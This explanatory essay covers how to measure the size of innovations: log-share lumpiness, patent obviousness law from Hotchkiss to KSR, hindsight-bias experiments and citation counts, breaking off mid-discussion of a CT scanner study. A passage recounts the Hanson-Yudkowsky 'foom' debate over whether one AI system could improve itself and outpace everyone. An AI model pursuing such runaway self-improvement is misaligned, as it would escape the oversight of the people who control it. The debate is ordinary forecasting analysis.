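# How to Measure the Size of an Innovation: Patent Law, Citations, Surprise and Compute

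## What makes one innovation bigger than another, and what is lumpy progress?

An innovation is a new idea, method or device that people put to use. Its size loosely means how far it goes beyond what came before. Patent examiners decide whether an invention differs enough from existing technology to deserve a monopoly. Funders and universities count citations to see which research mattered, and economists estimate how much an invention adds to output. In artificial intelligence (AI), researchers calculate how much computing power a new training method saves. These groups often disagree about an innovation's size, largely because they measure different things.

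### Improbability, effort and consequence

People may call an innovation big because the idea was improbable, meaning that hardly anyone would have thought of it given what was already known. They may also mean that it took years of work, a lot of money and many failed experiments to find, or that it greatly changed later technology, the economy or people's lives.

The discovery of penicillin was very improbable and had enormous consequences, but it cost almost nothing. In September 1928 the bacteriologist Alexander Fleming returned to a London laboratory from a holiday and noticed that mould had got into a dish of bacteria and that the colonies around it were dissolving. The discovery needed the right stray spore and someone who looked at the dish before washing it. The consequences came only after Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and their colleagues at Oxford purified the substance more than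 a decade later and manufacturers learned to produce it in bulk. Torcetrapib, a drug that Pfizer designed to raise "good" cholesterol, had nearly the opposite history. The idea was a fairly predictable next step, and Pfizer spent about $800 million on it before giving it up in 2006 because more patients were dying on it than on the comparison treatment.

In *Inventive Activity*, the economist Simon Kuznets (1962) split the magnitude of an invention into four parts: the technical problem it overcame, the further technical change it made possible, the resources spent on it, and its contribution to the economy. He expected some of these to be related, but not reliably. For example, he thought the Bessemer converter probably involved overcoming a harder technical problem than the open-hearth furnace, but the modern steelmaking of 1962 had developed from the furnace.

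Effort is the hardest of these to measure. If ten teams look for a drug and one finds it, Kuznets would count what all ten spent as the cost of the invention. He saw no reason to expect the cost of a single untested invention to follow its value, but thought the two were more likely to be related once the cost of failures was included. Effort can also be measured in different units. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) studies how much computing it took to develop particular AI techniques. Some took an enormous number of arithmetic operations because researchers had to train large models to test them. Others, such as better ways of splitting work across many chips, took few operations but needed many chips at once. A team with a small cluster and plenty of time could develop the first kind but not the second.

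Judging an invention by its consequences requires deciding how much credit it deserves for later improvements. A successful invention leads to many small and fairly obvious improvements, which together may save more money than the original did. Kuznets gave the example of machine spinning, which made cotton thread more uniform and so allowed small improvements in weaving. He would credit the spinning machine only with how much faster than usual such improvements arrived, and he admitted that this would be hard to calculate.

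### Lumpy progress and log shares

Lumpiness is the degree to which total progress across a series of innovations comes from a few large steps rather than many small ones. Accountants used the word for revenue that arrives unevenly, such as large donations, before the economist Robin Hanson brought it into discussions of AI. He wrote in 2016 that innovations are lumpy when "gain relative to effort varies over a wide range".

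To compute it, one needs to know what part of the total each step contributed. Improvements usually multiply: a method that makes a process 1.1 times as efficient does so on top of whatever efficiency the process already had. Ten such improvements give 1.1 to the tenth power, or about 2.6. Simple subtraction would treat them unequally, because the first adds 0.10 to the original level and the last adds 0.24, although each is the same proportional gain. Logarithms remove the difficulty by turning multiplication into addition. If the steps have multipliers m₁, m₂ and so on up to mₙ, the log share of step i is

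log mᵢ ÷ (log m₁ + log m₂ + … + log mₙ).

The shares sum to one, and the order of the steps does not matter. The largest share is a simple gauge of lumpiness.

| Steps | Combined improvement | Log share of the largest step |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps of 1.1 times | 2.6 times | 10% |
| Steps of 2, 1.2 and 1.08 times | 2.6 times | 73% |
| One step of 2.6 times | 2.6 times | 100% |

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used log shares to study whether a few large advances or many small ones reduced the compute needed to train language models. Extrapolating from small experiments, they accounted for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. Replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, which current language models use, contributed a factor of 352. Although 352 is only about a tenth of 3,360, it represents 72% of the progress on a log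 scale, because all the other changes together contributed a factor of less than ten.

How lumpy progress looks depends on how finely one divides the steps. Arimaa is a board game that its inventor designed to be hard for computers, and a program beat the top human players at it in 2015. A reader commenting on Hanson's 2016 post pointed to a paper that broke down the winning program's last year of gains, which came to about 400 points on the Elo rating scale. Equal differences in Elo points stand for equal ratios in the odds of winning, so the points already behave like logarithms. A couple of changes brought 80 points each, a few brought 25 to 35, and many brought less. The largest step therefore holds a fifth of the progress if each change counts as a step, and all of it if the whole year's work counts as one. Both ways of counting are valid, so a measure of lumpiness needs a rule for what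 counts as one step (a published paper, a released version, or a change that an experimenter can switch off separately), and two fields are comparable only under the same rule.

Small steps can also add up to a sudden effect. Another reader of Hanson's blog gave the example of the first nuclear bomb, whose explosive yield stayed at zero through many improvements until the assembled device yielded 22 kilotons. The wiki page *Lumpiness* makes the same point about AI, that a system might hardly improve through many small insights until the last missing one arrives. In such cases the capability is lumpy even though the ideas are not, so a record of one is a poor guide to the other. The page also makes the fair criticism that nobody has fixed how uneven a distribution must be to count as lumpy. It is safer to treat lumpiness as a matter of degree and report a number for it.

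### Why forecasters care

Hanson's 2008 blog debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, showed why the question matters. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected AI to arrive gradually, like the Industrial Revolution, with many people building on one another's inventions over decades. Yudkowsky thought that one system might improve itself, use the gain to improve itself further, and soon outgrow everyone else, a scenario both call "foom".

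Hanson later wrote that unusual lumpiness was the main reason he could see for expecting progress to concentrate in one place, because a team that found a big lump "might jump way ahead of the other teams". If that happens, the design of a single system matters a great deal. Otherwise, the world has to govern many systems of similar ability, which Hanson considers a different and harder problem.

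Lumpiness also changes how much warning there is before a breakthrough. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson imagined, as an illustration, a breakthrough that is two centuries away on average. If it depends on a single discovery that is equally likely in any year, the chance that it comes next year is 1 in 200. If it instead takes a hundred discoveries, one after another, each needing two years on average, the mean is still 200 years, but the standard deviation falls from 200 years to 20, and arrival within five years is practically impossible. With a mean of ten years, the single discovery has a roughly one in ten chance of arriving next year, while the hundred smaller ones would almost certainly take between seven and thirteen years.

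The dispute gained a test case in October 2017, when the company DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. Earlier versions had learned partly from human games and used two neural networks, one to propose moves and one to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero had a single network, started with no human games, and reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side on three grounds. First, the program played better without the Go knowledge humans had accumulated over centuries, whereas Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge to matter more than a system's basic design. Second, one laboratory had pulled far ahead of the rest. Third, in about two years Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human, without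 any self-improvement.

Hanson replied that a single large event should barely change an estimate of a distribution. A seismologist learns little about how earthquakes are distributed from one very large earthquake, because the existing estimate already allows for rare, very large ones. Hanson conceded that two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence.

Whether the reply succeeds depends on how rare such a lump was supposed to be. In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 10% chance to the view that AI is exceptionally lumpy, and thinks that on this view an advance like AlphaGo Zero has a 90% chance of appearing in a given decade. If the chance is 50% on the ordinary view, seeing one such advance raises the forecaster's 10% only to 17%, and seeing two independent ones raises it to about 26%. If the chance is 5% on the ordinary view, a single advance raises the 10% to 67%. The reply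 therefore depends mostly on Hanson's claim that AlphaGo, though a lump, was in line with seventy years of computing, a judgement he offered without figures. One point in his favour is that people noticed AlphaGo Zero because it was the most striking of a great many results, and even a field of mostly small steps will occasionally produce a striking one.

The second lump may have come with GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that OpenAI released in 2019 and 2020. In a comment under Yudkowsky's post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much the same could be said of these models, in which a simple standard design with a great deal of computing power beat many specialised programs. They count as a second lump if size means consequences, but arguably not if it means the improbability of the idea, because their gains came largely from scale.

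Hanson also gave an answer based on scope. He compared a Go program to a single product, which one clever change can transform, and compared a system able to do nearly all mental work to a national economy, which grows steadily because it averages over a great many innovations. If he is right, AlphaGo Zero could be a very lumpy advance and still be little evidence about general AI. The weak point is that general ability might also rest on a few ideas, which would leave little to average over.

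A big step gives a lasting lead only if competitors cannot copy it. Hanson, restating his view on Overcoming Bias in 2023, wrote that foom requires, among other things, that the leading venture keep others from using its key innovation while it grows. Some secrecy is possible, and *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) includes the case of a frontier company whose private data or secret methods never reach the rest of the industry. By one measure, the lead has been short so far. Epoch AI, a research group, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. But that gap reflects all of the leaders' advantages, so it doesn't directly measure how much any one discovery contributed.

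Yudkowsky asked what evidence, short of the world ending, would change Hanson's mind. Hanson asked for a formal dataset of software projects and their gains, and later proposed comparing how unevenly citations are distributed in machine learning and in other fields.

### What a usable measure must do

A measure that could settle such an argument needs a stated unit and baseline. The sizes of individual steps should add up to the total. The measure should also produce a result soon after the event, be hard to game, and give the same result however the idea is described.

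The measured size of an innovation can depend heavily on the unit. A classifier that goes from 90% to 99% accuracy gives 1.1 times as many right answers and makes a tenth as many errors. This step will therefore rank far lower in log shares computed from right answers than in those computed from errors.

The measured size of an innovation also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues showed that progress in training methods can look exponential when compared with one older method and nonexistent when compared with another. If the baseline is zero, the improvement can't be expressed as a multiple, because no number times zero equals 22 kilotons. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a survey of sudden jumps in technology, leaves out cases where a quantity first rises above zero, such as the number of Xootr scooters in the world on the first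 day of production.

Adding up gains can also fail, because improvements overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues tested changes to language models one at a time and multiplied the gains, they got a factor of 21.7, but the same changes combined gave 7.9. The logs of the separate gains would therefore add up to more progress than took place, unless they were first scaled down to match the measured total.

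Measuring an innovation's size quickly makes the measurement less accurate, at least when size means consequences. Kuznets noted that the economic value of a new invention is a forecast, and for most inventions it remains one. But a forecaster who wants to know whether AI is making a sudden jump this year cannot wait twenty years to see the returns.

Gaming is a familiar problem in AI, where developers can tune a model to the tests the public will see. The newsletter Interconnects reported complaints of this kind about one of Alibaba's flagship Qwen models. It said public benchmarks are easier to overfit than the leading labs' own view of which abilities matter.

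Stability under redescription, meaning that a measure gives the same result however the work is described, is probably the hardest condition to meet. DeepMind could have presented AlphaGo Zero as one advance or as three (one network in place of two, training without human games, and no hand-made features). Splitting the work into three papers would not have changed the program's strength, but it would have raised a count of papers from one to three and made the largest step smaller.

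## How does patent law decide whether an inventive step is big enough?

American patent officials and judges decide hundreds of thousands of times a year whether an invention goes far enough beyond existing technology. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention for about twenty years. To qualify, an invention must be new, useful and more than an ordinary practitioner would have come up with. American law calls the last condition non-obviousness, and European law calls it inventive step. It is a judgement about how unlikely people were to come up with the invention, given what they knew.

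The law professor Gregory Mandel, in *A Nonobvious Comparison* (2016), gives the usual reason for requiring an invention to be nonobvious. People will make obvious improvements even without patents, so a monopoly on one harms the public and brings nothing in return.

### From doorknobs to section 103

The Patent Act of 1790 let three members of the government grant a patent when they found an invention "sufficiently useful and important". One of them was Thomas Jefferson, then Secretary of State, who hoped to develop general rules, but they came slowly. The work took more time than the members could spare, so it passed to the courts. The Supreme Court recounted this history in *Graham v. John Deere Co.* (1966).

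In *Hotchkiss v. Greenwood* (1851) the US Supreme Court considered a patent on doorknobs made of clay or porcelain instead of the earlier wood or metal. It held the patent invalid because changing the material took no more ingenuity and skill than an ordinary mechanic in the trade possessed. Judges came to call the required extra ingenuity "invention", and they disagreed for a century about what the word meant. In 1891 the Court conceded that no definition would help decide a case. In 1941 it used the phrase "flash of creative genius", which seemed to make the inventor's state of mind part of the test. Judge Learned Hand complained in 1950 that the standard was as "fugitive, impalpable, wayward, and vague a phantom" as any in law.

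In 1952 Congress passed a new Patent Act. Section 103 denies a patent if the invention as a whole, despite its differences from the prior art (everything publicly known before it), would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. Under the original text, obviousness was judged as of the time of the invention. A reform that took effect in March 2013 changed this to the filing date for newer applications.

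The 1952 section ended by saying that how someone made an invention does not count against it. Congress apparently wrote this to abolish the "flash of genius" requirement. It also means that the law treats ten years of drudgery the same as a sudden insight, so effort is not formally part of the test.

In *Graham*, the Court concluded that section 103 left the required level of innovation where *Hotchkiss* had put it, and only changed what judges should look for, from "invention" to obviousness. It rejected some parties' argument that Congress had lowered that level.

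### The Graham inquiries

*Graham* requires a court to establish three sets of facts before it decides whether an invention was obvious. The case that gave the decision its name concerned a chisel plow, which drags steel shanks through the ground. The shanks broke in rocky soil. In 1950 Graham patented a spring clamp that let a shank ride over a stone and drop back, and he then patented a second version with the parts in a different order.

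The court determines the **scope and content of the prior art** by collecting the earlier patents, publications and products that bear on the invention. The law presumes that the skilled person knows all of them, even if the real inventor did not. For the plow, the prior art included Graham's own first patent and a clamp sold under the name Glencoe, which the patent examiner had never seen.

**The differences between the prior art and the claims.** Claims are the numbered sentences in a patent that define what it covers. Graham's second clamp placed the shank below a hinged plate instead of above it, as in the first, and held it with a bolt and a stirrup. His lawyers argued that the shank could now flex along its whole length and so absorb shocks. The Court found that the Glencoe clamp contained all the same elements and worked the same way mechanically.

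**The level of ordinary skill.** The court has to define the skilled person. A more expert person will find more things obvious, so this choice can settle a case. In the pedal case described below, the trial court chose someone with a degree in mechanical engineering, or equivalent industry experience, who was familiar with pedal controls for vehicles. The justices in *Graham* had no such finding and, as Mandel points out, relied on their own lay understanding of what a plow designer would know.

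The last step is the legal conclusion about whether the invention was obvious. The Court declared that anyone of ordinary skill who knew that flexing helped would have turned the parts over as Graham did. Mandel objects that neither Congress nor the courts have ever said how much ingenuity is enough. Patent law has no equivalent of Learned Hand's formula for negligence, the area of law to which the Court compared the problem. Under that formula, a person is careless if avoiding an accident would have cost less than its probability multiplied by the harm.

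Judges could therefore disagree about the same plow clamp. One federal appeals court upheld Graham's patent in 1955 because the clamp achieved an old result more cheaply and advantageously. Another struck it down in 1964 because the clamp produced no new result. The Supreme Court thought both had used the wrong test, but agreed with the second court that the patent was invalid.

In a companion case, *United States v. Adams*, the Court upheld a patent on a battery that used water in place of the usual acid, with electrodes of magnesium and cuprous chloride. Other batteries already used each kind of part, but published work warned against electrodes like these, and the combination worked unexpectedly well. A skilled person who had read the literature would have been unlikely to try it and would not have predicted the result.

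### The adjustable pedal

The fullest modern treatment of this question is the U.S. Supreme Court's *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc.* (2007), a case about accelerator pedals. In older cars the accelerator pulls a cable that opens the engine's throttle. During the 1990s manufacturers increasingly let a computer control the throttle, and the computer needs an electronic sensor to detect how far down the pedal is. Inventors had also designed pedals that slide forward and back to suit short and tall drivers. Claim 4 of Steven Engelgau's patent combined the two. It covered an adjustable pedal with an electronic sensor that is attached to the pedal's support and responds to a pivot that stays in place while the pedal slides forward and back.

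Almost every piece of this already existed. The table dates patents by filing year and trucks by year of manufacture.

| Earlier design | What it offered |
|---|---|
| Asano patent, 1989 | An adjustable pedal with one pivot that stays fixed, but no sensor |
| Smith patent, 1990 | Advice to mount the sensor on a fixed part of the pedal assembly, so that its wires do not chafe |
| '936 patent, 1991 | A pedal with an electronic sensor on a pivot |
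| Redding patent, 1993 | An adjustable pedal whose pivot moves too |
| Chevrolet trucks, 1994 | Ready-made sensors fixed beside the pedal and engaging its pivot shaft |
| Rixon patent, 1995 | An adjustable pedal with a sensor in the footpad, whose wires chafed |

The Patent Office had refused a broader version of the claim, without the fixed pivot, as an obvious combination of Redding and Smith. It allowed claim 4, which requires a fixed pivot, because Redding's pivot moves. Engelgau had not listed the Asano pedal in the application, so the examiner had no adjustable pedal with a fixed pivot to compare with claim 4.

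In 2000 General Motors chose the Canadian firm KSR to supply adjustable pedals for trucks with computer-controlled throttles. KSR took a pedal it had already designed and added a ready-made sensor. Teleflex, a rival that held the rights to Engelgau's patent, sued. KSR argued that claim 4 was obvious, and the trial court agreed.

The Federal Circuit, which hears most American patent appeals, reversed. It used the "teaching, suggestion or motivation" (TSM) test, which required a challenger to show that something in the prior art, the problem or the skilled person's knowledge gave a reason to combine the parts. Showing that each part existed was not enough, because nearly every invention combines things that people already knew.

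The Federal Circuit applied the test strictly. Asano had designed his pedal so that pressing it took the same force in every position, but Engelgau wanted a smaller, simpler and cheaper electronic pedal. The judges concluded that a designer with Engelgau's problem would have had no reason to turn to Asano. They also held that it didn't matter that the combination might have been obvious to try.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this decision. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that a reason to combine known parts can come from any need in the field, including market demand, and not only from the problem the patentee had in mind. He described the skilled person as someone of "ordinary creativity, not an automaton", who can use familiar things for purposes their makers did not intend. When a problem is pressing and has a limited number of known, predictable solutions, a solution that was obvious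 to try may be legally obvious.

Kennedy then explained how a designer of ordinary skill would get from Asano to claim 4. Computer-controlled throttles were clearly going to become standard, so pedal makers had a strong reason to adapt existing pedals to them. A designer who began with Asano had only to decide where to put the sensor. The '936 patent recommended the pedal assembly rather than the engine. According to Smith, the sensor should be mounted on the supporting structure and its wires kept still. Rixon's wires moved, and they chafed. The most obvious non-moving point from which a sensor could read an adjustable pedal's position was a fixed pivot. A designer could also have started with Rixon, looked for a way to stop the chafing, and arrived at Asano's fixed pivot.

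One of Teleflex's experts had called Engelgau's design a "simple, elegant, and novel combination", and Teleflex argued that Asano's pedal was too bulky and expensive to build on. The Court answered that faulting Asano's pedal for being worse than Engelgau's was itself reasoning from hindsight.

### The same pedal in Europe

The test under the European Patent Convention is whether an invention is obvious in view of the state of the art. To make the answer more objective, the European Patent Office (EPO) divides the question into three stages in *Chapter VII* of its Guidelines for Examination, and calls this the problem-solution approach. For example, the approach would apply to claim 4 roughly as follows.

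An examiner first chooses the closest prior art, the single document that makes the most promising starting point. In practice, according to the EPO's *Problem‑solution approach*, this document usually describes something that has a similar use and needs the fewest changes. Rixon's pedal is a good candidate because it is both adjustable and electronic. Asano's is another because it already has the fixed pivot.

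The examiner then defines the objective technical problem by identifying what the invention adds to the starting document and what technical effect the addition has. The problem is how to achieve that effect. If the starting document is Asano, the invention adds a sensor at the pivot that reports the pedal's position electronically, so the problem is how to make Asano's pedal work with a computer-controlled throttle. If it is Rixon, the invention puts the sensor in a better place, so the problem is how to stop the wires from chafing.

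*A Review of the “Problem and Solution” Approach to Inventive Step*, published in epi Information, warns that an inventive solution can look obvious if the wording of the problem contains pointers to it. For example, if the examiner asked how to fit a sensor to the fixed pivot of an adjustable pedal, the question would already give the sensor's location, and only the choice of sensor would be left to invent.

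At the third stage the examiner asks whether the skilled person would have made the change, not just whether they could have. Any competent engineer could have bolted a sensor to almost any part of Asano's pedal. The claim fails only if something in the prior art would have prompted the engineer to do it in the expectation of some improvement. Under the fuller guideline in xepc.eu's *GL G VII 5.3 Could-would approach*, the prompt can be implicit but must have existed before the filing or priority date.

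Starting from Asano, the engineer has a reason to add an electronic sensor because the industry was moving to electronic throttles, and the '936 patent shows a sensor on a pivot. Starting from Rixon, the engineer has to put the sensor on a fixed part, as Smith recommends, and then borrow the fixed pivot from Asano. That takes two further documents, and EPO examiners may treat the need to combine several as a sign of an inventive step. Claim 4 probably fails from either starting point, but the step looks larger from Rixon.

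Kluwer Patent Blog's *The problem of the closest prior art* (2020) notes that the EPO's guidelines allow more than one starting point, although one of the office's appeal boards has warned parties against trying document after document in the hope that one will work. A claim must be inventive from every reasonable starting point. In effect, the office measures the shortest distance from any of these to the invention, which is sensible because the size of a step depends on where it starts.

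The European test is close to the TSM test, since both depend on whether a skilled person had a reason to act. Because that reason can be implicit under the European test, it is closer to the flexible version of TSM that the US Supreme Court was willing to keep than to the strict version the Court rejected.

### Sales, waiting and failure as evidence

*Graham* also lets courts consider "secondary considerations" such as commercial success, a long-felt but unsolved need, and the failure of others. Judges have since added copying by competitors and widespread licensing. These facts roughly measure the other kinds of size. Sales and licences indicate value, and the years an industry waited for a solution measure time. Rivals' failed attempts measure effort, and come close to the total that Kuznets wanted to count when several teams pursue the same goal.

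Each is meant to show how improbable the invention was. Suppose all the necessary parts are available, many firms want the product, and the idea has an even chance of occurring to somebody in any one year. The chance that ten years will pass without it is then about 1 in 1,000, so if ten years did pass, the idea was probably harder to find than we supposed. This reasoning only works if the years are counted from when the last necessary part and the demand were both in place, since a need can go unmet for decades because a cheap material does not yet exist.

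The pedal had no such history. Chevrolet trucks had ready-made sensors by 1994, Engelgau dated his invention to February 1998, and demand for electronic pedals was still growing between those dates. Teleflex pointed to the commercial success of its pedals, but this persuaded neither the trial court nor the Supreme Court.

Commercial success is weak evidence even when it is real, because advertising, a strong brand or an established sales network can also produce it. The Supreme Court considered much stronger evidence in a case it heard together with the plow case. For years insecticide makers had wanted a sprayer that a machine could fit to the bottle and that would not leak in transit. From 1947 the Cook Chemical company sold its bottles with a spray pump hung around the neck in a cardboard holder. Workers had to attach the holders by hand, and pumps often broke or went missing. Its supplier,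 Calmar, tried to build an integrated version without complete success. Scoggin, a Cook Chemical officer, had perfected one by 1956, and it was soon widely used. Two lower courts upheld the patent largely on these facts. The Supreme Court still held the sprayer obvious, because it differed too little from earlier designs.

The Federal Circuit has been more willing to rely on such facts, and has written that they may be the most convincing evidence in the record. Lunney and Johnson (2012), in *Not So Obvious after All*, find this inconsistent, because courts forbid hindsight but consider sales and licences that came after the invention.

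### Judging with the answer in hand

Patent law bans hindsight because judges, jurors and examiners already know the invention when they decide whether it was obvious. The Federal Circuit often defended the teaching, suggestion or motivation (TSM) test as a protection against hindsight, and Mandel ran experiments to measure how much hindsight distorts these decisions and whether legal instructions reduce the effect.

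Mandel gave each mock juror one of two short written accounts, each based on a patent that had gone to court. The account described the field, the prior art and the problem facing the inventor. One group had to say whether a solution would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill. Another group read the same account with an added sentence that revealed the invention. In one account, the problem was how to teach baseball pitching without individual lessons, and the patented solution was a ball marked with finger positions. In the other, the problem was how to give a fishing lure a salty taste, and the solution was to mix salt into the plastic.

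Mandel combined two identical studies of the baseball case and found that 34% of jurors who had not seen the invention thought a solution obvious, compared with 71% of those who had. For the lure, the figures were 23% and 54%, though Lunney and Johnson report 59%. Knowing the answer changed the verdict of about half the jurors in one case and a third in the other. In comparable studies of negligence and other legal questions, it changed the verdict of 24% to 34% of jurors.

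Mandel (2006), in *Patently Non-Obvious*, reported that hindsight bias persisted despite legal safeguards, both when jurors were explicitly warned about it and when they saw evidence of secondary considerations. While *KSR* was before the Supreme Court, Mandel tested the instructions in dispute, and 271 Patent Blog's *Experimenting With KSR v. Teleflex* (2006) reported the results. When the prior art contained no suggestion to combine its parts, 42% found a solution obvious in foresight and 71% in hindsight. When it contained an explicit suggestion, the figures were 49% and 85%. Neither an instruction on the TSM test nor one on the *Graham* framework made a significant difference. So the TSM test did not protect inventors from hindsight, but contrary to its critics' claims, it also did not make jurors more likely to let a doubtful patent stand.

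Mandel proposes reducing hindsight bias by splitting the decision in two, so that people judge whether a solution would be obvious before they learn what it was. Choosing better-qualified decision-makers would probably help less, because in other research experts showed only slightly less hindsight bias than novices, and judges showed as much as lay people.

Lunney and Johnson raise two objections to the design. The first is that Mandel asked one group whether *a* solution was obvious and the other whether *this* solution was. That is a flaw, but it should have worked against the result, because any obvious solution makes the answer to the broader question yes. Their second objection is stronger. The jurors had about a page of background and none of the skill they were supposed to imagine having. Seeing the solution may have taught them something true about how hard the problem was, which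 a skilled person would have known from the start. On that view, the 34% was too low, and some of the rise to 71% was a correction. The experiments show that the verdict depends heavily on whether people judge before or after seeing the solution, but they can't show which figure is closer to what pitching coaches or ball makers would have thought.

Lunney and Johnson go further and defend some hindsight on economic grounds. A researcher cannot know in advance whether a problem will prove hard. If the law awarded patents by how hard a problem looked at the start, someone who met unexpected difficulties would lose the reason to continue, and someone who expected difficulties and met none would get an unnecessary monopoly. They would therefore judge an invention by how hard the work turned out to be. Effort would then replace improbability as the test. It may be a better basis for rewarding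 research, but it is not the test in section 103. They recognise that a problem may be easy for an exceptional inventor and hard for everyone else, and suggest that the failures of others would reveal this.

Courts do recognize that knowing the invention can make it seem more obvious than it was. A judge in an earlier case pictured the inventor in a workshop with all the prior art hanging on the walls. Someone who already knows the invention will look only at the few documents that lead to it, so the path will seem short. Kennedy's route from Asano to claim 4 may have this problem, since the parties assembled the documents after reading the claim. The concern is weaker for the pedal than for most inventions, because it came from a narrow field with few alternatives.

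### How often do the decision-makers disagree?

If trained people could judge obviousness reliably, different officials would usually reach the same answer. To test this, Mandel collected American decisions issued between March 2013 and the end of 2015. Examiners at the Patent Office decide first. The Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a panel of technically trained administrative judges, hears appeals from their decisions and also reviews issued patents that third parties challenge. District courts decide whether a patent is valid when an accused infringer challenges it.

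| Who decided, and in what kind of case | Decisions | Found non-obvious |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal board, after an examiner refused a patent | 100 | 37% |
| Federal Circuit, after the board refused one | 41 | 10% |
| Appeal board, on an issued patent that a third party challenged | 100 | 21% |
| District courts, in infringement cases | 100 | 58% |
| Federal Circuit, in infringement cases | 56 | 54% |

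The most telling figure is the 37% of appeals in which the board, with the same evidence as the examiner, found at least some of the refused claims non-obvious. Mandel notes that tossing a coin would have given 50%. That comparison is a little harsh, because applicants presumably choose to appeal the more doubtful refusals. Mandel replies that an appeal costs little compared with the value of a patent, so applicants should appeal plenty of weak cases too. Even so, the figure covers only refusals that were appealed.

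The gap between the board and the district courts on issued patents is harder to interpret. A challenger before the board only has to show that the invention was more likely than not obvious, while a challenger in court needs clear and convincing evidence. The board and the courts also heard cases on different patents. Mandel doubted that the burden of proof alone could explain a gap of 37 percentage points.

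Technical training did not seem to produce agreement. Board judges and examiners both have it, yet they disagreed with each other far more often than the board and the Federal Circuit did, even though most Federal Circuit judges have no technical background. The Federal Circuit may agree with the board partly out of deference, although it overrules lower decisions more readily on other patent questions.

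Courts have also changed how strictly they apply the standard, although the statute's wording on obviousness has barely changed. Lunney and Johnson found that when patent owners sued for infringement and lost on appeal, obviousness was the reason in about 65% of cases from the 1940s to 1982. The share was under 15% from 1984 to 2001, after Congress had created the Federal Circuit, and under 5% in 2005, then rose to nearly 20% after *KSR*. These shares depend partly on how often owners lost for other reasons, but *Cycles of Obviousness* (Holte and Sichelman, 2019) also reports substantially more findings of obviousness after *KSR*, with a larger shift in the district courts than in the Federal Circuit. Mandel's figures suggest that by 2015 both the district courts and the Federal Circuit had moved back towards their earlier habits.

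### A threshold without a scale

Patent law is useful for measuring innovations because it defines its baseline more explicitly than most other measures do. An examiner compares an invention with everything publicly known on a fixed date, not only with what the inventor knew. In Europe, the examiner must also write down the starting point and the problem to be solved.

The test gives a yes or no for each claim. Adams's battery passed, but the decision doesn't show by how much, and the law doesn't establish whether the clay doorknob or the adjustable pedal fell further short. Without a unit, inventive steps can't be compared or added. Some scholars would replace the yes or no with a degree of obviousness, or have an AI system take the role of the skilled person.

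A threshold also hides slow progress. Each improvement joins the prior art as soon as it is public, and the next one is judged against it. A technology could become ten times better through fifty obvious steps, none of which deserves a patent, while another that improved as much in one leap would get one. The patent record would show the leap but none of the first technology's progress. If every step in both fields were just large enough to pass, the record would show fifty inventions against one, but not how much the steps within a field differed in size.

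Applicants also partly control what is judged, through how broadly they write their claims. The Patent Office rejected Engelgau's broader claim and allowed a narrower one for the same pedal only because the examiner did not know about Asano. Reaching a final verdict is slow when someone contests the patent. The first application for the pedal dates from January 1999, the Patent Office granted the patent in May 2001, and the Supreme Court held claim 4 obvious in April 2007.

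## What do citation counts and market values say about an innovation's size?

Patent law classifies each invention as either patentable or not. Economists who want to know how much bigger one invention is than another usually measure the consequences of each, in citations from later work or in dollars earned.

### Counting forward citations

The front page of an American patent lists earlier patents on related technology, which limit what the new one can claim. Applicants have a legal duty to disclose any they know of, and the examiner decides which references go on the final list. A forward citation is a reference from a later patent to the one under study. A firm that spends money improving an old invention presumably thinks it worth improving, so economists treat many forward citations as a sign of importance. The same reasoning applies to scientific papers, although their authors choose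 their own references.

A patent's citation count depends on when one takes it. *Market value and patent citations* (Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg, 2005) reports that the most cited American patent since 1976 was one that Union Carbide received in 1984 for a class of crystals used as catalysts. It had 227 citations by 1996 and 349 by July 2003, so its measured size grew by about half in seven years although the invention had not changed.

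*The NBER Patent Citations Data File*, which describes the standard dataset of American patents, suggests two ways to correct citation counts for age. One is to divide a patent's citations by the average for a comparable group, and the other is to estimate statistically what drives citation rates. Hall and colleagues use the usual timing of citations to estimate a patent's lifetime total. If patents typically collect a quarter of their lifetime citations in the first five years, for example, a patent with 10 citations after five years gets a lifetime estimate of 40. This correction fails for patents with no early citations, because their estimates stay at zero even though later inventors will cite some of them.

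Citation rates differ even more between fields than between years. *Universality of citation distributions* (Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano, 2008) found that a 1999 paper with 100 citations was about 50 times more common in developmental biology, where the average paper had 39 citations, than in aerospace engineering, where it had 6. Radicchi and colleagues therefore divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. On that scale, an aerospace paper with 20 citations (3.5 times the average) outranks a developmental biology paper with 100 (2.6 times). They warn that the higher score does not make the aerospace paper more important, since a paper can dominate a very narrow specialty. Dividing by the average also removes any real difference between fields in the size of a typical advance. Specialties within one science need the same adjustment, as Radicchi and Castellano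 (2010) found for the Physical Review journals in *Rescaling citations of publications in Physics*.

Many individual citations mean little. Hall and colleagues describe a survey of inventors about the patents that their own patents cited. About half of the citations did not seem to involve any flow of knowledge from the earlier invention, and only a quarter indicated a strong connection.

### Checking citations against money

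If citations measure consequences, heavily cited inventions should also be worth more. Trajtenberg (1990) tested this in *A Penny for Your Quotes* using computed tomography (CT) scanners, which combine X-ray measurements into cross-sectional images of the body. He collected all 456 American patents in the field up to 1986, the prices and features of every scanner on the American market, and more than 2,000 records of sales to hospitals. He used the hospitals' choices to estimate how much they valued each feature, and so how much better off each year's new scanners made them. He compared these yearly gains with each year's patents.

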